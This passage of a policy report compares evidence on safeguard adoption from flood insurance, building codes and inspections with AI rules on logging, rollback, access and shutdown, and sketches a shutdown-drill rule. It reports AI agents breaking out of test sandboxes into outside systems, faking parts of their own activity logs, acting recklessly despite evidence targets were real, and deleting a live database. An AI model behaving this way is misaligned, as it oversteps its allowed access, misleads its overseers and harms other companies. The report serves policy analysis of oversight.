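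A company's first explanation of an incident can also be sincere but wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. By September it had concluded that the models had ignored evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. It said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. A properly sealed network would have prevented these break-ins under either explanation, but clearer instructions would have helped much less if the models were inclined to carry on regardless.

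Anthropic has given METR broader terms than OpenAI did. METR has eight weeks, which can be extended by agreement, and can examine records from outside the period of the incidents. Employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. With that access, METR could ask why nobody tested the internet connection before January and whether anyone had suggested doing so.

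## Trials and policy evaluations of ways to raise adoption

OpenAI and Anthropic added several safeguards within weeks of discovering their accidents. Getting an organization to add them before an accident is harder. In other fields, governments, insurers and software companies have tried many ways to get people to adopt safeguards, mostly with homeowners who face floods, hurricanes or wildfires. Their methods range from rewording a message, which people can ignore, to making it illegal to build an unprotected house.

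### Messages about the risk

Rewording a warning costs almost nothing. In web experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues, giving people the 30-year chance of a flood instead of the yearly chance raised insurance purchases by up to 15 percentage points, but by only about 6 points among people in flood-prone counties.

In *Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand*, Bradt (2019) tested the same change against two other messages. The 320 participants imagined owning a $300,000 coastal house with a 1% chance each year of a flood causing $75,000 of damage, an expected loss of $62.50 a month.

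| What people read | Change in what they would pay for insurance each month |
|---|---|
| The yearly chance only | None (comparison group, average $58.30) |
| The yearly and 30-year chances | No clear change |
| Both chances, with photographs of floods and facts about recent hurricanes | $12.50 more |
| A short lesson on reading 1% as "1 in 100" | $10.74 less |

With about 80 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the longer period. The comparison group's average offer was also already close to the expected loss, which left little room for the longer period to improve it. Participants were spending imaginary money, and real homeowners in the flood records behaved quite differently.

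The results of the probability lesson give reason to doubt that training will make managers more careful. Bradt suspects the lesson reminded people how small a 1% risk is, so that it fell below the level at which they pay attention. The evidence for a fall is weak by the usual statistical standard, but there was no sign of a rise.

Official information can also lower adoption if it is wrong. Weill (2023) estimated that updates to American flood maps after Hurricane Katrina reduced insurance take-up. The new maps put fewer properties in high-risk zones and wrongly left out five million, mostly in neighborhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents. The maps also help determine who must buy insurance, so people feeling safer can't explain the whole drop. Still, a regulator that wrongly labels some AI systems "low risk" could similarly lead the companies responsible for them to adopt fewer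 safeguards.

### Protection unless someone declines it

A default changes what happens to people who never decide. Robinson, Botzen and colleagues (*Default options and insurance demand*, 2021) asked 1,187 homeowners in the Netherlands and Britain to imagine moving into a house with a 1 in 1,250 chance of flooding each year. Half could add flood coverage to their home insurance for €64 a year, or the equivalent in pounds. The other half already had the coverage and could remove it to save the same amount.

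Making flood coverage the default made Dutch homeowners 17 to 18 percentage points more likely to end up insured, but it made no overall difference in Britain. Few Dutch homeowners have ever bought flood insurance or been flooded, while most British homeowners have flood coverage as part of their ordinary home policy. The default did raise coverage among British people who reported no experience of flood insurance or flooding. This suggests that defaults work best on people who haven't yet formed a view, and many companies that have just started using AI agents are probably in that position.

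Robinson and colleagues also found that only 39% of the British homeowners said they had flood insurance, although the true figure is about 95%. A default can therefore protect people who don't know they are covered. With insurance, this matters only when someone needs to make a claim. It is a bigger problem for rollback, because an engineer who doesn't know a backup exists won't look for it in an emergency.

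*Encouraging Resiliency With Auto-Enrollment in Supplemental Flood Insurance Coverage* (Conell-Price, 2021) evaluates a default that a private American insurer tried on real purchases. The insurer sold optional coverage that cost $35 a year and paid up to $10,000 toward rebuilding with flood-resistant materials. Automatically including this coverage in applications raised take-up from 12% to 35%. The insurer assigned the default by region and date, not at random, so the researchers adjusted for regional differences using sales from an earlier period, when everyone had to opt in.

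About two thirds of applicants still went without the extra, so most evidently noticed it and removed it. Some of the rest may have paid without noticing, so a default that charges people needs a stronger justification than a free one.

In the largest example, which is close to AI safeguards, Google automatically turned on two-step login for more than 150 million people and saw 50% fewer stolen accounts among them (Kim, 2022, *Making you safer with 2SV*). SC Magazine's *Google mandatory two step verification cut compromises in half* describes the figure as a comparison with accounts that Google had not enrolled. The two groups probably differed in other ways, since HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022) reports that Google began with accounts that were already suitably set up. The owners of those accounts may have been more careful, or more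 active and so more exposed to attack.

The 50% is far below the 99% that Meyer, Romero and colleagues estimated for Microsoft's business accounts. The two companies studied different accounts and made different comparisons, so neither figure is a reliable guide to the other. Kim did not report how many users turned the extra step off again, which would have shown how many disliked it and how many had just never got around to turning it on. But even a much smaller benefit would be impressive for a change that required nothing of most users until their next login.

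Safer default settings work better for raising adoption among deployers than among developers. When a cloud company delays every deletion by 48 hours, or a coding platform separates test databases from live ones, all its customers get the protection at once. Leading AI developers build most of their own internal tools, so no vendor can set safer defaults for those tools.

### Discounts, grants and loans

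Financial incentives should raise adoption where price is the obstacle. Florida requires home insurers to offer discounts for stronger roofs and other protection against hurricanes, and these discounts can reach 47% of the premium. Ge, Kalda and colleagues (*Uneven Adaptation*, 2026) studied more than 18 million policy records from the state's insurer of last resort to see whether larger discounts led more people to install these protections.

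They used the fact that the discounts are a percentage of the premium, so a higher premium makes the discount worth more. Suppose a household pays $2,000 a year and could get 25% off by spending $5,000 on its roof. The discount saves $500 a year and repays the cost in ten years. If the premium rises to $3,000, the discount saves $750 a year and repays the cost in less than seven. But the household must also find another $1,000 a year for insurance before it can start saving for the roof.

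On average, the higher premiums had no clear effect on protective work. Households did more of it in areas with expensive homes and less in poorer areas. Those with smaller houses, which cost less to protect, also did more. Ge and colleagues inferred that the larger reward motivated people who could afford the work, but that the higher premiums took money from those who couldn't.

This is good evidence against relying on insurance prices alone, but it doesn't show what a discount would achieve by itself, because the reward and the bill always rose together. Ge and colleagues recommend matching grants or cheap loans for poorer households, which is sensible given their results, though they tested neither. Cash may matter, since Conell-Price reports that even modest flood protection costs more than $9,000 for an average home and that 47% of American households would struggle to pay an unexpected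 $400 bill.

A startup that is short of cash may resemble the poorer households, but a large AI developer does not. In the earlier example, storing 30 days of internal logs cost $375 a month, so a government subsidy of half would save the developer less than $200 a month, which could hardly change its decision. Money is more likely to matter when it goes to the people who are inconvenienced. In the Pakistani football experiment, a bonus of about a month's earnings for two workers raised adoption where the prospect of lower material costs for the owner had not.

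### Conditions in contracts

An insurer or a large customer can refuse to deal with a company that lacks certain safeguards. In the British government's cyber security survey, such conditions made some organizations want a security certificate. That doesn't show that their systems became safer. As the Ontario hospitals illustrate, a completed form may not reflect what people do.

In theory, an insurer should be a better inspector than a hospital manager because it loses money when a safeguard exists only on paper, but it learns slowly which requirements prevent rare losses. Suppose an insurer requires tested rollback from 100 clients and not from another 100, and the requirement halves a yearly accident rate of 0.5%. Over ten years, it would expect about 2.5 accidents in the first group and 5 in the second. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so the insurer would have little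 basis for deciding whether to keep the requirement.

An insurer could learn faster by checking the safeguard directly, for example by occasionally watching a client restore a backup. That costs more than sending a questionnaire, so a competitor that skipped the checks could offer a lower premium.

### Liability

Greater liability targets firms that put other people at risk, but the studies of environmental hazards that Trout cites suggest it has less effect on firms that couldn't pay the damages.

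Related evidence comes from housing. A homeowner with a large mortgage and little equity can default after a flood and leave the lender with much of the loss. *Understanding the role of home equity in flood insurance demand*, a working paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, finds that the option to default makes people less likely to buy insurance. Wagner thought this option explained little of the low take-up. Both can be right if the effect exists but is small.

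Neither finding shows how much extra care a new liability rule would produce. In the flood case, the homeowner's loss harms no outsider who could sue. The evidence that firms take less care when they can't pay damages doesn't measure how much a new rule would increase their care. Such a rule also wouldn't change the behavior of a manager who treats a 0.5% risk as zero. The theoretical case for liability is strong for AI accidents that harm outsiders, but there is very little direct evidence to support it.

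### Building codes

The evidence for mandates is much better, because fires and storms hit protected and unprotected houses in the same places, which allows a direct comparison. After a fire in the Oakland hills killed 25 people in 1991, California began requiring fire-resistant roofs on new homes in many hazardous areas. In 2008 it extended the rules to walls, vents, windows and decks. In *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, Baylis and Boomhower (2021) collected records for nearly all American homes exposed to wildfires between 2000 and 2020, including those that survived.

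One study compared homes of different ages on the same street in the same fire. A home built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990, a 40% reduction in risk. The improvement appeared abruptly in homes built just after the building codes changed. Newer homes showed no similar advantage in parts of California without the codes, or in four other western states.

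Those other states had several programs that urged homeowners to protect their houses voluntarily. If the programs had worked as well as the code, newer homes there might also have survived more often than older ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the programs, because they were also aimed at owners of old homes, and a benefit shared equally by old and new homes would not show up in it. But builders not covered by the codes clearly did not adopt the same protection on their own.

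Florida's building code shows similar benefits against wind. The state wrote it in response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 (Wharton, 2019). Simmons, Czajkowski and Done examined insurance losses in Florida and estimated that each extra dollar of construction cost prevented $2 to $8 of damage over the life of a house (*Building for Disaster*, The Regulatory Review, 2017). One of them wrote in a PreventionWeb article that the code reduced damage by up to 72%.

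More recent work suggests a smaller but still large effect. Kyoto University's *Assessing hurricane wind damage from above* (2026) describes how David Wolf and Kenji Takeuchi used aerial images taken after Hurricane Irma to look for the blue tarps that people put over damaged roofs. Among more than a million homes, those built just after the code took effect were 22% less likely to suffer damage than those built just before, and their damage was 27% less severe. If cost is proportional to severity, the code reduced expected damage by

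1 − 0.78 × 0.73 ≈ 43%

Simmons and colleagues compared homes built in different decades, so some of their 72% may come from newer materials and less wear. Homes built a year or two apart differ much less in materials and wear, which makes the 43% more likely to be an effect of the code.

| | California wildfire code | Florida wind code |
|---|---|---|
| Homes compared | Older and newer homes on the same street | Homes built just before and just after the code |
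| Measured effect | 40% lower chance of destruction | About 43% less expected damage |
| Extra cost of a new home | $15,660 | About $4,930 |

Whether California's code is worth its cost depends on where the house stands. Baylis and Boomhower assumed that a third of owners would have taken the same measures anyway, so the measures themselves must reduce the chance of destruction by about 19.5 points. They put the total loss from a destroyed home at roughly $978,000. At a 0.45% yearly chance of a serious wildfire, the average saving is

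0.0045 × 0.195 × $978,000 ≈ $860 a year

The savings over 40 years, discounted at 5% a year, are worth about as much as the code costs. For a house in a safer place, the savings would not cover the cost on average, although the owner might still want the protection because few people are fully insured.

Counting the benefit to neighbors lowers this break-even point. Fire spreads from house to house, and a home within ten meters of one that meets the code is about 2.5 percentage points less likely to burn. With four such neighbors, the code pays for itself at a yearly chance of 0.27%. Owners deciding alone would ignore this benefit, the same problem Kunreuther and Heal described with airlines. The code solves it without anyone having to know whether an owner misjudged the risk or didn't care about the neighbors.

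Timing matters even more than neighbors, because replacing the roof and outer walls of an existing house costs $62,760, four times as much as meeting the code during construction. Baylis and Boomhower concluded that a full retrofit makes sense only where the danger is extreme. The corresponding rule for AI would apply first to new agents and new internal tools.

### A mandate that few lenders enforced

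A mandate to buy flood insurance in the United States left many homes uninsured. *Reauthorizing the National Flood Insurance Program* (Kunreuther, 2018) recounts that few homeowners bought policies in the program's first five years, so in 1973 Congress required insurance for properties in high-risk zones with a mortgage from a federally backed or regulated lender. More than forty years later, only 49% of residences in those zones had insurance, which the paper attributes to lenders that did not enforce the rule.

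Poor enforcement is only part of the explanation, because many owners have no such mortgage. A RAND study covered by Insurance Journal (2006) found that the mandate applied to only 50–60% of single-family homes in the most flood-prone areas. If it applied to 55%, and a fifth of the other owners bought insurance by choice, those voluntary buyers would make up 9% of all homes. To reach the overall rate of 49%, another 40% of all homes would have to be insured under the mandate. Nearly three quarters of the owners it covered would then be complying, which is incomplete but higher than the overall rate.

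The flood insurance mandate raised take-up, according to the Office of Financial Research's paper, but lenders have to check each policy every year. Builders only have to meet a wildfire code once, because the roof stays on the house. A mandate for restore drills would be closer to the flood rule, because someone would have to keep checking that the drills were done.

Enforcing a rule well can add a good deal even when the rule is already working. Czajkowski finds in *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation of a Statewide Building Code* that careful local administration and enforcement of Florida's building code reduced losses by a further 15–25%.

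The best-known randomized evidence on inspections comes from workplaces. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for a safety inspection with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that it had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Because the state chose at random, this is stronger evidence of cause than most studies of regulation provide. The result may not carry over to AI safeguards, though, because workplace injuries are common enough to count and an inspector can see a missing guard on a machine more easily than an access token with too many permissions.

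### The case against mandates

Critics of mandates say the rules become outdated. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that adopting and enforcing new wildfire codes can take three to ten years, and notes that California revised its 2008 fire hazard maps only once, in 2022. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a rule that named a particular monitoring tool could be obsolete before it took effect.

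A rule can avoid some of this by requiring a result. California lets builders choose their roofing material. To earn the top fire rating, a material must go 90 minutes without catching fire in a laboratory test in which technicians place a burning piece of wood on it in a strong wind. Similarly, a rule could require a company to restore yesterday's data within four hours and let its engineers choose the method. Such a rule would last longer, though someone would still have to review the four-hour limit from time to time.

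Box-ticking is a more serious danger for AI than for roofs. The wildfire and hurricane studies address this objection in their own field because they measured surviving houses instead of completed forms. AI rules could rarely be tested this way, since serious accidents are few and often hidden. Regulators would have to create their own tests, for instance by making unannounced requests that a company stop a group of agents or produce the log of a particular task.

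Mandates may also make people careless. The Cato Institute's *Do coastal building codes make stronger houses* warns that flood rules can create a false sense of safety or shift responsibility away from homeowners, who then take more risks. The 40% reduction in California already accounts for any damage caused by carelessness among owners of newer homes, such as failing to clear dry brush, but it does not account for people who moved to a dangerous area because the code reassured them. A company that met a logging rule might likewise give its AI agents more power than it otherwise would.

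Small firms have the strongest objection to detailed rules, because they spread the fixed cost of compliance over fewer employees. If keeping records for a regulator takes 200 hours a year at $100 an hour, a firm with 10 employees pays $2,000 per employee, and a firm with 10,000 pays $2. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales or survival, but an inspection is brief, and complying with a detailed rule takes work all year. In housing, buyers seem to cover some of the cost. *Wildfire risk and home prices*, a study published in 2026, finds that the extra price of homes built under California's code roughly equals the cost of basic fireproofing. A small software firm could recover its costs this way only if customers could see the safeguard and valued it. Exempting small firms would leave out cases like PocketOS, so it would make more sense to exempt agents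 that can't delete data, spend money or reach other companies' systems.

Finally, a regulator can be wrong about the risk. In Baylis and Boomhower's model, a mandate changes the behavior only of those who would not have adopted the measure voluntarily. If a share μ of N firms would have adopted it anyway, and each adoption brings society a benefit B at a cost C, the mandate gains

(1 − μ) × N × (B − C)

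Among 1,000 firms like the hypothetical one, a third would buy the $1.5 million safeguard unprompted, and a mandate would make the rest buy it too. If the yearly chance of an accident is 0.5%, each purchase brings $5 million of benefit and the mandate gains society about $2.3 billion over ten years. If the chance is only 0.1%, the benefit is $1 million and the mandate wastes about $330 million. A regulator that cared only about the average result should impose the mandate if it thought the 0.5% figure had more than a one in eight chance of being right. High running costs would weaken this case, which would largely disappear for a safeguard that cost $4 million. Uncertainty about the chance of an accident is therefore a good argument against a mandate only when the safeguard is expensive.

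Politics may limit mandates more than any of these objections do. Baylis and Boomhower note that Oregon and Colorado tried and failed to adopt statewide wildfire codes. California and Florida both acted after disasters, when voters were paying attention. The published version of Baylis and Boomhower's study, *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (2026), again finds large gains in survival from the codes, including for neighboring homes.

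| Remedy | Measured effect | Works on | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time frame | Up to 15 points more purchases in one set of experiments, no clear effect in another | Error | Moderate for small stakes, weak for real purchases |
| Emotive message | $12.50 a month more for imaginary insurance | Error | Weak |
| Default | 17–23 points more take-up, but none overall among experienced buyers | Error | Fairly strong for households |
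| Discount tied to the premium | None on average, with gains in richer areas and losses in poorer ones | Incentives | Fairly strong, but only for this kind of discount |
| Grants and loans | Not measured in the Florida study that recommends them | Incentives and lack of cash | Weak |
| Insurers' and clients' conditions | More interest in certificates, effect on security unknown | Incentives | Weak |
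| Liability | Less care where firms can't pay, effect of new rules unknown | Incentives | Weak for rare harms |
| Building code | About 40% less destruction or damage | Both | Strong |
| Compulsory insurance with little checking | Higher take-up, but about half of high-risk homes still uninsured | Both | Moderate |
| Random inspections | 9.4% fewer injuries | Both | Strong for common injuries, indirect for rare disasters |

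## AI rules on logs, access and shutdown, compared with that evidence

Most AI laws are harder to check compliance with than California's wildfire code, under which an inspector can look at a roof and tell whether it complies. The American laws passed so far require the largest developers to publish and follow a safety plan, but let them decide most of what it contains. The European Union also requires specific safeguards for some uses of AI, including logs and a way to stop the system, but those requirements have not taken effect yet.

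### Safeguards that EU law names

The EU AI Act sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, migration control and access to essential services, and AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the system works. Other articles require developers and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. Six months can be too short, since Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in.

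A log of technical events can also leave out what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on complying with the article, argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight, which a list of inputs, outputs and errors doesn't capture. Such a log from OpenAI on June 27 would show the alert and that the test continued, but not why staff let it continue.

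*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. This applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no time limit and doesn't mention practicing a shutdown. Overseers must also be able to reverse the system's output, which is the closest the article comes to requiring rollback, though reversing a job applicant's rejection is much simpler than restoring a deleted database.

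These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance, which made the burden on companies heavier than expected. That reason is fair, because companies that build logs before anyone has defined a good one may have to build them twice. But safeguards cost least to add at the design stage, and systems already on the market when the duties start get a grace period. A system first sold during the extra 16 months might therefore not have to comply until its developer makes a major change to its design.

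The bigger limitation is that the duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, which doesn't normally include a coding agent that can delete a company's live database. They would therefore have done little to protect PocketOS or Replit's customer.

### Plans that developers write themselves

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, places most of its duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. It must cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to serious incidents, and risks from internal use. The law doesn't require logs of agents' actions, rollback or a shutdown mechanism.

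Developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. xAI's framework commits the company to fully shutting down a system in some circumstances, so if the law covers xAI, the state could fine it for breaking that promise. A developer that never promised a shutdown would face no such fine, which gives company lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. The fine is also small for a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, which takes in $1 million about every ten minutes.

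New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Polk describes two tiers of requirements and says the largest developers must implement, publish and follow a framework. Governor Hochul had complained that the original bill was not specific enough, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services also gets broad power to write and enforce rules. Those rules could matter more than the statute's wording if they require something an inspector can test.

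The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also relies mainly on plans. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the code to show they meet the AI Act's duties for such models. The safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, commits signatories to write and follow a risk framework and to protect unreleased weights.

| | EU high-risk duties | EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
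|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Automatic, kept at least six months | Not named, but developers must report serious incidents | Not named in SB 53 |
| Rollback | Overseers can reverse an output | Not named | Not named in SB 53 |
| Access control | General cybersecurity duties | Secure the model and its infrastructure | Framework must cover security of unreleased weights |
| Shutdown | Stop button or similar, where appropriate | Not named | Not named in SB 53 |
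| Start date | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 | January 2026 in California, January 2027 in New York |
| Who checks | National authorities | The EU's AI Office | California's attorney general, New York's Department of Financial Services |

The access rules for general-purpose models mostly concern people who might steal or tamper with a model. They barely cover what the model itself can access, which was the weakness at PocketOS and in Anthropic's tests. A developer could fully protect its model's weights and still give an agent a credential with unrestricted access.

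### Research models that the rules miss

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face apparently didn't count as one. Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency office told legislators in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

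KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exception for tests as covering what OpenAI was doing. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the wording better, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. After they wrote in July, METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthened the evidence of deception. The condition about catastrophe remains the hardest to meet. It also requires a developer to judge how much an incident matters before reporting it to the people responsible for making that judgment.

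The law's narrowness was partly a political choice. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists changes that limited some incident categories to cases of actual harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and exempted assessments of internal use from public disclosure. Developers still send the state confidential summaries of those assessments, normally every three months, though each developer can propose a different schedule.

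EU law has a similar gap. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a model goes on the market, and the main model in the break-in never did. The Act also excludes research and testing before release, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That exclusion doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a closed environment.

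OpenAI might still have had to report, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, also took part. Even then, the incident would have to meet the Act's definition of "serious", which includes death, serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights. It is uncertain whether stolen credentials and private code qualify as serious harm to property. A developer looking for a reason not to report would therefore have two reasonable arguments.

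*OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI urged the state to extend the law to cover monitoring during training and evaluation, a year after the company had opposed the law.

### A kill switch, audits and agents' records

California's SB 1047 would have required the largest AI developers to maintain a shutdown mechanism and undergo yearly outside audits. Eight members of Congress called the risks it was meant to address "hypothetical". Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in his veto message, quoted by KQED, that a law aimed only at the most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security".

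Events have weakened the first criticism more than the second. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. But a kill switch alone might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI could have stopped the test on June 27 but chose not to. Audits might have helped more if an auditor had asked who was supposed to decide whether to stop the test.

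The main federal proposal, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is a bipartisan bill that would require yearly audits of whether large developers follow their frameworks. At least every six months, a licensed outside organization would also have to assess whether the very largest developers' frameworks are good enough. These assessments would cover internal use, and the reports would have to describe any limits on the assessors' access. The bill would also require loss of control to be reported within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, and fines could reach $1 million a day. LegiScan lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

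Assessors would have a reason to be strict because they could lose their licenses if models they approved turned out to be unsafe. METR and Redwood reviewed the break-in on weaker terms. According to Mission Local, their review covered June 26 to July 13, a longer period than Forlini reported, but they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

However, the bill's safety standard would let developers skip safeguards that are worth their cost. They would only have to reduce risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $10 billion of expected benefits and $1 billion of expected loss would pass without a $1 million shutdown tool that would cut that loss by $100 million. A better standard would be whether each further safeguard is worth its cost.

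Regulators could also raise the bill's thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, the bill might no longer cover some of those models. California's law instead requires officials to recommend each year whether to change its definitions.

Industry critics object to what one called an "aggressive auditing regime", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed assessors to detailed technical standards because assessors can change their methods as the technology changes. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, hope the bill will create a market for independent checking and give insurers something to rely on. Freedman runs an organization that promotes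 this model.

Anthropic circulated a different bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. It would let evaluators work without a license, and the government could block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company said it would rewrite that part.

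Auditors may not be ready for the work any of these bills would give them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance, of which the lowest matches the best current practice and the top two aren't yet feasible. It also warns that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and recommends legal protection, or "safe harbor", for researchers and auditors who act in good faith. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company has to report only what its own risk assessments find, it has a reason to assess less carefully. Extending safe harbor to developers that report their own faults would address this problem.

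Others want access to the records themselves. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish traces of what engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to have complete transcripts after serious incidents. METR's proposal is easier to defend, because a public trace of a successful break-in could contain working attack instructions and other people's data, but Delangue's would let outsiders check the investigators' conclusions. A law could give investigators the full records and require a redacted version for everyone else.

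### Which remedies the rules resemble

| Rule | Closest remedy | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | A building code for developers and a default for deployers | National authorities |
| EU code of practice | A voluntary program | The AI Office |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Public reporting, as in Ontario's hospitals | No routine inspections under SB 53 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Public reporting with an audit | Independent auditors |
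| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A mandate for one safeguard | Yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Public reporting with repeated inspection | Yearly audits, and assessments every six months for the largest |

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems fit the evidence on remedies best. Because developers must build in the logs and the stop button, their customers get both without having to choose them. These duties also most resemble building codes, the remedy with the strongest evidence. But logs are useful only if someone keeps storing and reading them, so compliance with the six-month rule will need repeated checks, as the flood insurance mandate did.

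SB 53 and the RAISE Act resemble the public reporting that achieved little in Ontario's hospitals. They are somewhat stronger than that comparison suggests, because SB 53 prohibits misleading statements and protects employees who report dangers, and an employee who knows that a drill never took place is a much better check than a form. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* identifies independent audits as the main difference between Illinois's bill and the California and New York laws. An audit is more likely to detect a false record if the auditor tests the safeguard directly.

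These rules do little to change who pays for an accident. They impose fines for missing documents, false statements and broken promises, and the money goes to the government, not the victim. A developer that follows a weak framework could harm outsiders and owe nothing under SB 53, although the victims might still sue under ordinary law.

### Designing a shutdown rule

A shutdown rule would be easier to inspect than a framework because an inspector can measure how long a shutdown takes. A workable rule for the largest developers might have four parts.

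- Capability: the developer can stop every running copy of a chosen model within an hour, including research jobs, block new ones and cancel the agents' credentials.
- Drill: twice a year, without warning, it stops a sample of jobs and records the time.
- Outside check: an inspector chooses the day and the jobs, and confirms the result from computing records.
- Penalty: a developer that misses the limit has 30 days to fix the fault and repeat the drill, after which daily fines begin.

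A one-hour limit would be demanding, since OpenAI needed more than five hours in July just to begin halting its test. It would still be useful, because the agents at Hugging Face had done much of their damage within 13 hours. A developer could save a copy of each job before stopping it and resume the work later.

The inspector should pick jobs from power, billing or scheduling records, because a sample drawn from the developer's own list would miss any job the developer had overlooked, as OpenAI overlooked a research model in July. With a complete list, a modest sample works well. If the stop command fails on 2% of jobs, a drill on 200 random jobs has a 98% chance of including at least one failure.

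Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research computing, or about $1.1 million an hour, and the chosen jobs use 5% of it. If each drill sets those jobs back two hours, two drills a year cost about $230,000. The other costs below are rough guesses.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Building the tool for $2 million, spread over five years | $0.4 million |
| Two engineers to maintain it | $0.8 million |
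| Two drills | $0.23 million |
| Outside inspector | $0.2 million |
| Total | About $1.6 million |

If a fast stop would prevent $250 million of a $1 billion loss, the rule pays for itself when the yearly chance of such an accident exceeds about 0.65%. A developer that would bear only a quarter of the loss would not do this voluntarily unless the chance reached 2.6%. Stopping all research twice a year would test the shutdown more convincingly, but it would raise the total cost to about $6 million and the break-even chance to 2.4%.

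On average, fines have to cost a developer more than it saves by ignoring the rule. If an inspector has an even chance of catching a developer that skips everything, a single $1 million fine costs the developer $500,000 on average, less than the $1.6 million it saves. Thirty days of fines at $1 million a day would cost it $15 million on average. Fining a developer for its first failed drill would be a mistake, though, because it would reward developers for running easy drills. A developer that reports a fault and repairs it on time should not be fined for the fault, but should still be liable for any harm to outsiders.

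A working stop command helps only if someone uses it, so the rule could also make pausing the default after a serious alert, as OpenAI has since done internally. The pauses could cost far more than the drills, perhaps $5 million a year, as estimated earlier.

A central stop command also creates a risk, because an attacker or an angry employee who gained control of it could halt a service that hospitals rely on. Requiring two people to approve a stop would reduce that risk and add a few minutes, which a one-hour limit allows. For services that customers can't do without, the developer could switch to an older model instead of shutting the service down.

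Finally, the shutdown command would reach only computers the developer controls. It couldn't stop an agent that has copied itself to someone else's servers. It also couldn't stop downloaded copies of a model like Z.ai's, so any check on downloadable models has to come before release.
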